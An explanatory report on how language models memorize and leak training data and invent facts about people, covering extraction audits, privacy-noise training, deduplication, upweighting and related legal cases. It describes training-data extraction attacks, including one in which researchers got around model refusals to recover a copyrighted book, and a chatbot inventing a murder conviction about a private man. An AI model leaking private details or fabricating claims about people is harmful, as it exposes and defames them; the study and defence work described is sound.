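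Because longer prompts draw out more memorized text, a model reveals more to people who already know more. Someone with the first half of an obituary has a better chance of getting the second half than someone with only a name. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes work showing that models can also memorize a text from partly overlapping passages, without identical copies. An obituary that three websites reprinted with small changes may therefore be easier to extract than you would expect from counting exact copies.

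Membership inference has been much less successful against large pretrained models. Nemecek and colleagues cite tests by Duan and colleagues on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which attacks did little better than guessing when the training data were very large. Models fine-tuned on small, specialized datasets remained vulnerable.

### Whole books

Recent audits have recovered much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times as much of some books as the researchers had expected in the worst case. This led them to reconstruct a highly memorized book from a short opening passage.

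Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered almost word for word from each.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
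| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. It also shows an extreme case, because they tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones Llama was known to have memorized, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

A model's weights can contain a text even when an audit recovers little of it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), further training on novels raised the share of a book that researchers could recover by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15. In some experiments, the share rose even when the novels were by a different author.

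Many people have quoted and copied these books, so the results fit the early finding about repetition. They are weak evidence about a text that appeared once.

### What makes a model memorize secrets

*TRAP*, from September 2026, examines rare personal details more directly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays containing realistic substitute names and contact details, on invented job applications, and on medical cases to which they had attached invented patient numbers. They split each dataset in half and trained one model on each half. A secret's score is:

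score = average over its tokens of [ln(probability from the model that saw it) − ln(probability from the model that didn't)]

Anything a model can learn from either half, such as the usual format of a phone number, raises both probabilities and cancels out. This method is close to Feldman's with-and-without comparison but needs two models instead of thousands.

Memorization increased with longer training, smaller datasets and higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step). Whether a model memorizes a secret depends on more than how many times it is trained on it. In one run with a low learning rate, a model made 129 passes over its data, and its memorization of 20 rare medical cases stayed at chance level. With the standard rate, 24 passes made the diagnoses about 4,400 times as probable as they were under the model that hadn't been trained on those cases.

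Another experiment tested whether models memorize only what they can't work out. A hidden rule computed each job applicant's portal number from other details in the file. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorized almost none of the numbers, but they memorized the numbers when the rule was too complex to learn. This matches the condition in Feldman's theorem that only unpredictable answers need storing.

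Model size had no consistent effect on memorization when training stopped at the best point, but larger models memorized more if training continued. The early finding about size may therefore depend partly on how long developers train their models.

### How much early stopping helps

Developers often end training when the loss on held-out data stops falling. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared this with longer training across 35 combinations of five rules and seven dataset sizes.

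| Average over 35 settings | Stopped at the best point | Trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a training secret, relative to an unseen one | 2.6 times | 111.6 times |
| AUC for detecting training secrets | 0.73 | 0.88 |

If the same ratios applied to a birthday, the model would have about a 0.7% chance of giving the right date with early stopping and a 31% chance without it. Early stopping removed most of the leakage, but an attacker could still detect many of the secrets.

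Early stopping, which ends training when validation loss is lowest, works worst for rare secrets in data that are otherwise easy to learn. One experiment used a training set of 2,000 job applications, 20 of which asked for the applicant's favourite number. The answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere else in the file, so a model could give it only by memorizing it. When a model was trained on those 20 examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one pass, because there was no pattern to learn. In the full set, the ordinary applications kept improving validation loss for about ten passes, and each pass gave the model another chance to memorize the 20 numbers.

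As a result, the probability ratio for the secrets in a 70-million-parameter model was 66 times as high after training on the mixture as after training on the 20 alone. In a 160-million-parameter model, it was 15 times as high. These figures are rough, since three runs of the smaller model gave ratios of 99, 2,459 and 8,671. In a related test with medical cases, the effect disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which learned the easy task within one or two passes.

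Ordinary documents have the same structure. Most of an essay is somewhat predictable, but a phone number in it is not, and the rest of the text determines when training stops. A validation curve that shows no overfitting is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't memorized private details.

The remedy that gives the paper its name adds a penalty to the training loss for each token:

penalty = w × max(0, token's score − ε)

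Here w sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a tolerance. The penalty applies only when the model gives a token more probability than the model trained on the other half would, so developers don't have to label which details are sensitive. In the test with 20 favourite numbers, the 160-million-parameter model memorized them almost perfectly without the penalty. The penalty brought detection close to the level for an untrained model and raised the loss on new applications by only a few thousandths of a nat.

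This is consistent with Feldman's theorem because the accuracy tests used new applicants, so forgetting the old ones did not lower a model's accuracy. If users later asked about the same 20 people, the protected model would no longer be able to give their numbers. The method also trains the final model on only half of the data, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

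### Why stored facts can be hard to recite

Feldman proved that a near-optimal learner must store examples that appear only once in its training data, but extraction audits mostly recover text that appeared many times. This is partly because a model needs to store much more than some information about a passage to recite it.

To recite a passage, a model has to get every token right. Suppose someone's ten-digit phone number appeared once in training, and this raised the probability of each correct digit from 10% to 50%. The probability of the whole number would rise from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,024. This roughly ten-million-fold increase is strong evidence of memorization, but the model would still produce the full number only about once in a thousand tries.

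The standard test, which requires a model to reproduce 50 tokens, is stricter still. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90% and samples at random, it reproduces all 50 about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 61% of the time. The test therefore picks out passages to which the model gives very high probability, usually those that appeared often in its training data. A birthday is much shorter, so storing it is almost the same as being able to state it. The theorem concerns single answers of this kind. Brown and colleagues' theorem covers long records, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract them.

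The other part of the explanation is that real models may not store many singletons. They are not necessarily near-optimal on rare facts, and Gu and colleagues found that models learned almost nothing about people when text about them made up too small a share of the training data. This could explain why membership inference works poorly on large pretrained models, but the traces could also be too faint for current attacks to detect. When an audit fails to extract an obituary, the model may never have stored it, or may have stored it without being able to recite it.

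Extraction results give only a minimum for how much a model has memorized, because auditors who look for exact wording miss facts that the model outputs in different wording. Auditors also need a copy of the original text to compare with the output, which is easy to get for a famous novel but hard to get for a notice in a local newspaper.

### True and false claims about private people

When a model gives a specific detail about a private person, the detail may be a leak if it is true or defamatory if it is false. The user usually can't tell whether it is true, because true and false details come in the same confident wording and there may be no public source to check.

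In March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy organization based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority about an answer from ChatGPT. A Norwegian man with no public role had asked who he was, and ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never been charged with a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. These details might have come from training data or lucky guesses, and either way they made the invented crime easier to believe.

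The complaint is based on the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In it, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until its answers about the man are accurate, and to impose a fine. Ireland's regulator has since taken over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. ChatGPT no longer gives the story, and noyb attributes this change to ChatGPT's use of web search.

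Fine-tuning a model to answer accurately about a private citizen could create a privacy problem, because the model would have to learn more of his personal details, which it could then reveal to strangers. Training it to say that it doesn't know him would avoid this.

Even a simple correction can be difficult. When an earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, raised a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. That complaint went from Austria to Ireland, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed it as pending after two years and five months. The heise article also describes a journalist whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal because it confused him with the cases he had covered as a court reporter. This error has a different source from the one about the Norwegian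 man. The model had apparently stored a real link between the journalist's name and the crimes, but not the fact that he had reported on them.

Developers also can't easily tell whether a detail is memorized or invented. In a case that began with a complaint in the Netherlands, OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about someone. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) says that OpenAI found no instance of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified personal data from future training. The regulator closed the case without ruling on whether the model contained personal data.

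Lawyers also disagree about whether the accuracy rule covers invented statements, since it applies only to personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that an invented statement is personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. On that test, an invented murder conviction presented as news would seem to qualify.

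### Court rulings on what the weights contain

Courts hearing copyright cases have disagreed about whether models store the works they memorize. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music collecting society, against Suno, a US company whose AI generates songs. The case concerned six well-known songs that the model could reproduce in response to fairly simple prompts. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court treated memorization inside the model as a form of copying that the legal exception for text and data mining did not cover. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared this memorization to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a copy.

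The judgment is not yet final, according to the law firm CMS. GEMA won a similar case against OpenAI in November 2025, and Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes that ruling as under appeal.

Also in November 2025, an English judge found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty Images, which brought the case, received permission in December to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025).

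The two findings could both be right about what models store. A model may hold a recoverable copy of a hit song that appeared many times in its training data, but nothing recoverable of a typical stock photograph. Audit evidence can therefore decide such cases. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in two US lawsuits where judges found that training can be fair use, the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce their works to any substantial degree.

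If data protection authorities followed the Munich court and inferred what a model stores from what it can reproduce, they would easily detect a celebrity's widely published details. They could miss a phone number that appeared once in the training data, even if it left a strong statistical trace in the weights, because the model might not reproduce it.

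## Trials of deduplication, upweighting and privacy noise

Text that appears many times in the training data is the easiest to extract, so removing the copies is an obvious way to reduce leakage. But the singleton bound ties invented facts to the share of facts that appear only once, which suggests that repeating those facts could reduce invention. Researchers have tried both approaches, as well as dropping facts that a model can't learn and adding noise during training to protect individual records.

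### Removing copied text

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) examined four standard datasets, including two whose creators had already tried to remove duplicates. One of those two, the web collection C4, still contained the same 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times.

They built two deduplication tools. The first finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and deletes the extra occurrence. It sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other. The second compares whole documents by the five-token runs they share and keeps only one document from each group of near-copies.

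| Dataset | Training documents with a near-copy | Training tokens in a repeated 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| RealNews (news) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| LM1B (single sentences) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Models with 1.5 billion parameters were then trained on C4 with and without the copies. When the ordinary model generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied word for word from its training data. Deduplication cut that rate by a factor of ten. Perplexity was no worse, and in some cases up to 10% lower, although the deduplicated model had less text to learn from.

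Deduplication has a large effect because recitation rises much faster than the number of copies. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), models generate a passage that appeared ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If the same pattern holds in between, recitation grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies. A model trained on deduplicated text reproduced about one-twentieth as much of its training data as a model trained on the original text.

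Deduplication changes very little for text that was already unique. A private citizen's obituary that one newspaper printed once stays in the data. Its main protection is that models rarely reproduce such text verbatim and that the attacks tested in the same paper detected it at close to chance level.

Deduplication also misses some copies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that the deduplicated C4 models memorized less, and suggested that they still memorized some text because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes is necessarily imperfect. Exact matching misses copies with small edits, which can still lead to memorization. *Merlin* (2026) cites work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye in which near-copies added about 0.8 times as much memorization as exact ones.

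Open models trained on deduplicated data still recite memorized text, and examples are easy to find. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) uses a public list of memorized passages, with 20,000 for each of two Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of their corpus.

### Copies and independent mentions

Deduplication inflates the singleton rate without changing which facts are missing from the data. For example, a dataset that mentions 400 facts once and 60 facts ten times each has 1,000 mentions and a singleton rate of 40%. Keeping only one mention of each fact raises the rate to 100%, but the chance that the next mention concerns a new fact is still about 40%.

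Even the original 40% is a good estimate only if people wrote the 1,000 mentions independently. If each of the 60 facts came from a single page that other sites copied nine times, the ten mentions of each fact amount to one observation.

| Where the 600 repeated mentions came from | Independent mentions | Singletons among them | Estimated chance that the next mention is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate writers for each fact | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
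| Ten writers for 30 facts, one copied page for each of the other 30 | 730 | 430 | 59% |
| One copied page for each fact | 460 | 460 | 100% |

Software that only counts facts can't tell these three cases apart, but comparing the wording can help. As Lee and colleagues point out, people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one copied the other or both quoted the same source. A shared passage of 50 tokens is therefore good evidence of copying, while two differently worded death notices are probably separate mentions. A developer who wants to estimate missing facts should remove the copies and keep the separate mentions.

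This distinction matters less for learning. A model can learn a birthday from a page that appears a hundred times even if nobody wrote about it independently. Removing 99 copies of the page might push its facts below the learning threshold that Gu and colleagues found.

### Facts that deduplication can delete

Near-copies don't always contain the same facts. Much of the near-duplicate text that Lee and colleagues found in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated and differed only in names, places and dates. Two travel advertisements, for example, had the same wording but different airports. Most of the near-duplicates they saw in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as reports of sports results, which contain arbitrary facts like scores.

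The same could happen to birthdays. Imagine a memorial website that fills in a 200-token template with each person's name (two tokens) and date of birth (three). Two such pages share 183 of the 209 different five-token runs they contain between them, or 88%. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, the chance of flagging a pair with overlap s is:

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

At 88% the filter flags the pair almost every time, at 70% about 30% of the time, and at 50% almost never. A second check, which measures how many edits would turn one page into the other, would also find the memorial pages nearly identical. The filter would then keep one person's page and delete the rest, which contain the only mentions of the other people's birthdays. The largest group of near-copies in C4 contained 250,933 documents.

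Such a loss would barely change perplexity, because the few tokens in a date are a tiny part of the text. Perplexity can even improve as factual accuracy falls. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found models that often predicted articles on a topic better than a rival model did but made a smaller share of true claims when writing about it. So the evidence that deduplication is harmless is strong for language in general but weak for rare facts.

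### Upweighting in simple word models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) challenges the policy of always removing duplicates. Miao and Kearns tested the singleton bound directly, first in bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. A bigram model can easily produce a false record, because the year it writes after "drama" can come from any drama in its data.

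Researchers varied the singleton rate from near 0 to 100% by drawing facts from power-law distributions of varying steepness. Each model trained on 10,000 draws and then generated 10,000 records. The share of false records rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0 to about 50%, so about half of the output was true even when every fact was a singleton. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. With 10,000 draws, a singleton rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of 50%, the bound implies that miscalibration was at least about 44 percentage points.

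Developers can't normally calculate miscalibration, since it requires the true frequency of every fact. Miao and Kearns prove a version of the bound that replaces it with a quantity measured on the training sample:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − √(KL/2) − sampling terms

KL is the divergence between how often training facts fall into each group of equally probable statements and how often the model generates statements from that group. The replacement adds a sampling term, which with 200 groups and at 99% confidence is 2.7 percentage points for 100,000 facts and 8.5 points for 10,000.

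Next they deliberately miscalibrated the models. They added one extra count for every pair of neighbouring items in some of the training records, which is the same as training on those records twice. The singleton rate of the original data stayed fixed. Repeating 312 of the 5,000 records (about 6%) halved hallucination in some cases, and the effect was greatest where the singleton rate was high. As the number of repeated records approached the whole dataset, hallucination returned to its starting level, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

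Halving is a surprisingly large effect, because repeating the chosen records raised their share of the counts only from about 6% to 12%, if those records were typical. Ramesh and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with invented statements about a person, a food and a place, and repeated the chosen facts ten times instead of twice. They found only a modest decrease, which did not grow steadily as they repeated more facts. Their training samples were much smaller, at 200 statements, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

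### Upweighting in language models

For their second test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies. Each gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, in one of several sentence patterns. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The researchers measured falsehoods in freely generated biographies, and separately tested whether the model could complete a prompt about a particular person, such as a sentence that stops just before the birthday.

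Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster, hallucinated less and answered prompts more accurately, perhaps partly because they had less to learn. Each training sample contained 10,000 biographies, which can cover at most about 5,800 people at a singleton rate of 15.5%, compared with nearly 10,000 at a rate of 99.8%.

The result that attracted the most attention came from T5-Small, with a singleton rate of 27.65%. After ordinary training for about two thirds of the run, the researchers repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and prompted accuracy stayed about the same. In a model that continued ordinary training, accuracy kept rising slowly and hallucination stayed high.

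The best timing depended on the type of model. T5 models process the input with one part of the network and generate the output with another, while GPT-2 models, like most current chatbots, use a single network that generates text from left to right.

| Models | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end | Repetition at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | No change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
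| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8 to 10% less | More hallucination | Little or no change |

In the GPT-2 models, the method that worked well in T5-Small made things worse, and the best alternative achieved about a quarter of the benefit seen in T5-Small. Miao and Kearns suggest that developers choose the timing based on architecture, but results from two models of each type are weak evidence for how to train a much larger one. The significance tests in the main text compare calibration before and after repetition, so they do not measure how stable the drop in falsehoods would be in new runs.

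Of the amounts of repetition compared in T5-Small, repeating 15% of the examples five times at the end of training gave the best balance of cost and benefit. Some settings with a higher singleton rate cut hallucination by up to 62%, at 2.5 times the cost of ordinary training.

### More knowledge or a narrower range?

A model can make fewer false statements because it has learned more facts, or because it generates more text about the few it has learned well. In the T5-Small experiment, the second explanation could account for most of the change. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times makes them 0.50/(0.95 + 0.50), or 34%, of the training data in the last stage. Suppose the model's free output mentions people in those proportions, with no errors about the repeated people and the same error rate as before for everyone else. Hallucination would then fall by about a third without the model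 learning anything new about the people in the other 95%.

Miao and Kearns explain their own result similarly. They attribute it to a redistribution of confidence, which makes the model less likely to generate text from the uncertain region where singletons and plausible falsehoods look alike. The flat prompted accuracy also fits this explanation, because a prompt about a named person fixes the subject, so the model cannot switch to an easier one.

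The measured benefit applies to free generation, which most factual questions don't involve. Someone who asks a chatbot for a particular private citizen's birthday gains nothing if the model has become more inclined to write about other people.

A narrower range is also a drawback in itself. Miao and Kearns compare the risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They recommend checking which examples receive the extra weight. They leave open whether heavy repetition would harm rule-based tasks, such as adding 17 and 38 or counting the letters in a word.

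Privacy may be the biggest obstacle. The experiments did not test leakage, but in the deduplication research, models recited passages that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that appeared once. Repetition may have a different effect in fine-tuning on short biographies. Still, nobody should repeat real people's records to make a model more truthful without first testing how much of that information the model would leak.

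### Strengthening rare facts

The repeated biographies were a random sample, so some of the repetition went to people the model already knew. Miao and Kearns expect that repeating only the singletons would work better, but they have not tested this. According to the narrowing account, it might work less well for free generation, because repeating obscure names helps less there than repeating familiar ones. It should help more with answering questions.

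The short restatements that gave Gu and colleagues a 20-fold gain in facts learned come closer to that aim. Because they use new wording, they avoid the long identical passages that drive recitation. But restating a personal detail, such as a birthday, also makes it easier to retrieve and therefore to leak.

A developer can also increase memorization without repeating anything. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, mixed the usual training loss with a sharpened version of it:

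total loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the model's raw scores by a small number, here 0.1, before turning them into probabilities, which exaggerates any lead one token has over another. If the right token has a probability of 40% and the only alternative has 60%, the ordinary loss is 0.92 and the sharpened loss is 4.07. If the probabilities are swapped, the losses are 0.51 and 0.02. Training with a high α therefore strongly pushes the model to make the right token the most probable one.

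The researchers inserted 50 question-answer pairs from each of five public tests into the training data and held out another 950 from each. In all 30 combinations of model and test, accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α, by 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range. The increase was generally greater for larger models. Accuracy on the held-out questions barely changed. In another experiment, on open-ended answers, truthfulness improved and calibration did not get worse.

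Passages that occurred only once also became easier for the models to predict. Rare sequences remained harder than frequent ones, though the gap in loss narrowed from about 4.4 at α = 0 to 2.5 at α = 0.8. Zhang and Emami built the method to study memorization, not as a remedy. If used as one, it would have the same drawback as repetition, because it doesn't distinguish a dosage instruction worth memorizing from a phone number in the next paragraph.

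### Dropping facts to make room

Because a model's storage is limited, another approach is to train it on fewer facts. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the facts in the training data exceed what a model can hold, a model trained in the ordinary way recalls fewer of them than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is greater when a few facts are very common and most are rare, as in a power law.

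The method uses the training loss to choose the data. If the loss on a fact stays high, the model isn't storing it, so presenting it again takes up training effort and may disturb other facts. The method limits how many facts stay in the data and evens out their frequencies, which gives rarer facts a larger share. On partly artificial data with unpredictable facts, this raised accuracy to the model's capacity limit.

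*Cram Less to Fit More* describes pretraining a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters on Wikipedia text annotated with facts about people, places and other entities. With pruned training data, the model memorized 1.3 times as many of those facts as with standard training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. According to the paper's lay summary, the pruning did not hurt general language ability.

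This agrees with what Gu and colleagues saw when they kept only some of their invented biographies and repeated those more often. It also suggests that trained networks fall short of the ideal learner Wang and colleagues describe, which would ignore the surplus facts even if they were not pruned from the training data.

Feldman is one of the three authors, and the result doesn't contradict his theorem, which doesn't limit how much a model can store. A small model has to leave some facts out, so we must choose which. We can use the loss to identify facts that the model is failing to learn, but not facts that nobody will ask about.

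Pruning has mixed effects on honesty. If it increases the number of correct answers, a model that answers every question will give fewer wrong ones. But the model has no training data on the people whose birthdays were dropped, so it will make up their dates unless it can decline to answer. Pruning also prevents the dropped records from leaking, though it may make the records that get more weight in their place easier to extract.

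### Fine-tuning with privacy noise

Ramesh and colleagues tested how differential privacy affects truthfulness by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They mixed 231 articles about science and 124 about AI with 20,000 others, because private training needs a large dataset. They trained the model to write each article from its title.

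Software split each generated article into small claims and checked them against the real article. FactScore is the percentage of these claims that are correct. Smaller values of ε mean stricter privacy.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without privacy noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points on AI and 4.0 on science. With ε = 16, the gains shrank to 0.9 and 1.5 points, and with ε = 8 the AI score fell slightly below the original model's, though the difference could be due to chance. Private fine-tuning therefore prevented most of the new learning, but it did not erase what the models had already learned, since private and ordinary fine-tuning gave about the same scores on articles from the original training data.

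The private models filled the articles with wrong details instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. Omitting those details would not necessarily have lowered their FactScore, which counts only the claims a model makes. The models also tended to repeat the same false claims across attempts, so a check that asks a question several times and looks for changing answers would miss errors like these.

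Five graduate students in computer science found the same pattern when they rated claims about AI from 30 articles without relying on the software's verdict. Among the better half of the articles, the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. The students' agreement with the software on individual claims was weak to moderate, so the automatic scores are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring exact error rates.

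The privacy guarantee in this experiment covered sequences of 512 tokens, not people or articles, so someone whose details were spread over several sequences would have weaker protection than the stated ε. Even this limited guarantee visibly reduced accuracy.

### A model pretrained with privacy noise

Google pretrained VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy, at ε = 2. Ramesh and colleagues gave it the same task and compared it with models trained without privacy noise.

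| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 on every set. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the noise, because Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data, while Gemma 2 was trained on the same data mixture but is twice as large. The differences are large and consistent enough that the noise is the most likely main cause.

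The most striking result came from the science articles, which were written after 2020. They were probably in VaultGemma's training data but can't have been in that of GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. Yet private training left VaultGemma with about as many correct claims on those topics as GPT-2 XL.

### How noise turns into false claims

Ramesh and colleagues looked for the cause in the next-token probabilities. They counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability and found that the number grew as privacy became stricter. When a model samples from a flatter distribution like this, it picks a wrong token more often, and a wrong surname or year then becomes part of the article.

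Flattening does not fully explain the increase in hallucination, because private training sometimes changed the ranking of tokens. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes output more varied, also flattens the distribution but leaves the most likely token in first place. Private training preserved the ranking and accuracy on text that GPT-J had seen in pretraining, but on the new articles the ranking shifted and hallucination increased.

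The bigram experiment had 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places, so there were 1,000 possible person-food pairs. The 200 training statements covered at most 200 of these pairs, leaving at least 800 with a count of zero. To make the model private, the researchers added random noise to every count and then replaced negative counts with zero. This gave about half of the pairs with a count of zero a positive count.

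At a moderate setting of ε = 3, the noise has a scale of 1 and adds 0.5 on average to each empty pair. The 800 empty pairs gain 400 counts in total, twice the 200 that came from real statements, so most of what the model then writes about people and food has no basis in the data. Upweighting also miscalibrates the model, but it moves probability toward statements in the training data, which is why it reduced hallucination while the noise increased it.

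The comparison is loose because a neural network doesn't keep a table of counts, but it shows that losing calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. Under the singleton bound, poor calibration lowers the minimum rate of falsehoods, but the actual rate can stay above that minimum.

### How often a private model must see a fact

Since differential privacy protects single records, a model trained with it should still be able to learn a fact that appears in many records. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass over the data, and training lasted 15 passes. They trained GPT-2 from both its pretrained weights and random weights.

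Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none. For the very loose setting of ε = 1,311, the paper gives two different thresholds, 7 and 30 repetitions per pass. The model with random weights needed 30 repetitions per pass at that setting and learned none of the facts at stricter settings.

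These thresholds are much higher than the privacy guarantee requires. Raising the probability of a birthday from 1 in 365 to near certainty takes an ε of only about 5.9, so at ε = 13 the guarantee would permit a model to learn a birthday from a single record. In practice, the noise prevented the model from learning facts that appeared hundreds of times in training. Better algorithms could in principle recover some of these facts without weakening the guarantee, but the one alternative Ramesh and colleagues tried, distributing the noise adaptively, did not help.

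The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and its dataset was small, while private training works best with large ones. The exact numbers therefore won't carry over to commercial models. VaultGemma clearly learned a great deal at ε = 2. But a model trained with meaningful privacy will not memorize a birthday that appears in only one obituary, and unless it has learned to decline, it will make up a date when asked.

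Ramesh and colleagues did not train their models to express uncertainty or refuse. They expect that such training could reduce the conflict between privacy and truthfulness but not remove it. Their models also had to write a full article from a title, a task that encourages filler. The results show that privacy noise leaves gaps in a model's knowledge and that an ordinary model fills them with invented claims. A different kind of later training might prevent this.

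### Suppressing memorization in a finished model

Some researchers try to reduce recitation in models that are already trained. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off attention heads, the parallel units that carry information between positions in a transformer. They searched for heads they could switch off without worsening a model's score on a standard test of text prediction, then checked how many known training passages the model still recited.

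With 729 of its 1,200 attention heads switched off, GPT-2 XL completed 473 passages word for word from their first 32 tokens, down from 5,540. Its perplexity on the test improved from 10.08 to 9.16. The Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters recited 2,875 and 3,500 passages, down from 20,000 each. Across all models and settings, recitation fell by 44 to 94%. Switching off the same number of heads at random also stopped most recitation, but it ruined the model, raising GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 147.

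The choice of test makes these results look better than they are. The researchers selected the heads using other text from the same test collection, so the improvement may come from tuning the model to that collection. When they selected heads using a different test, they could remove fewer, and recitation fell less.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not measure factual accuracy, but they did measure the margin between Pythia-2.8B's first and second choices of token. The change reduced this margin from 8.8 to 3.6 on memorized passages and from 2.0 to 1.9 on others, removing most of the extra confidence that goes with memorized text. If a stored birthday depends on the same extra confidence, the model might start to give wrong dates for people whose birthdays it used to get right, much as a privately trained model does. Testing this would require questions about rare facts, because perplexity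 is not enough to detect the problem.

Unlearning alters a trained model to remove chosen content, which someone must first identify. If it removes a person's birthday, the model has to guess or decline when asked for it, just like a model that was never trained on the obituary. A model also has to guess or decline when asked about people whose details were protected by the memorization penalty that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested.

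### Effects of each remedy

Where the table says "likely", the entry is an inference from other experiments and not a measurement.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Hallucination | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing copied text | Perplexity as good or better; some rare facts likely lost with near-identical pages | Little direct evidence | 10 to 20 times less recited text; almost no change for text that appeared once |
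| Repeating a random 5% of examples | Prompted accuracy held steady, but ordinary training would have improved it | About 40% lower in T5-Small, 8 to 10% lower in GPT-2; higher in GPT-2 when done late | Likely higher for the repeated records |
| Adding short restatements | 20 times as many facts learned in one experiment | Likely lower for the restated facts | Likely higher for the restated facts |
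| Sharpening the training loss | Higher on questions seen in training, unchanged on others | Lower in one test of open-ended answers | Likely higher, including for text that appeared once |
| Dropping facts the model can't learn | 1.3 times as many facts recalled | Likely lower overall, but the model must guess about dropped facts | None for dropped records; likely higher for those given more weight |
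| Privacy noise | Most of the gain from fine-tuning lost; VaultGemma 5 to 11 points below Gemma 3 | Higher, with invented details in place of missing ones | Strictly limited for each record |
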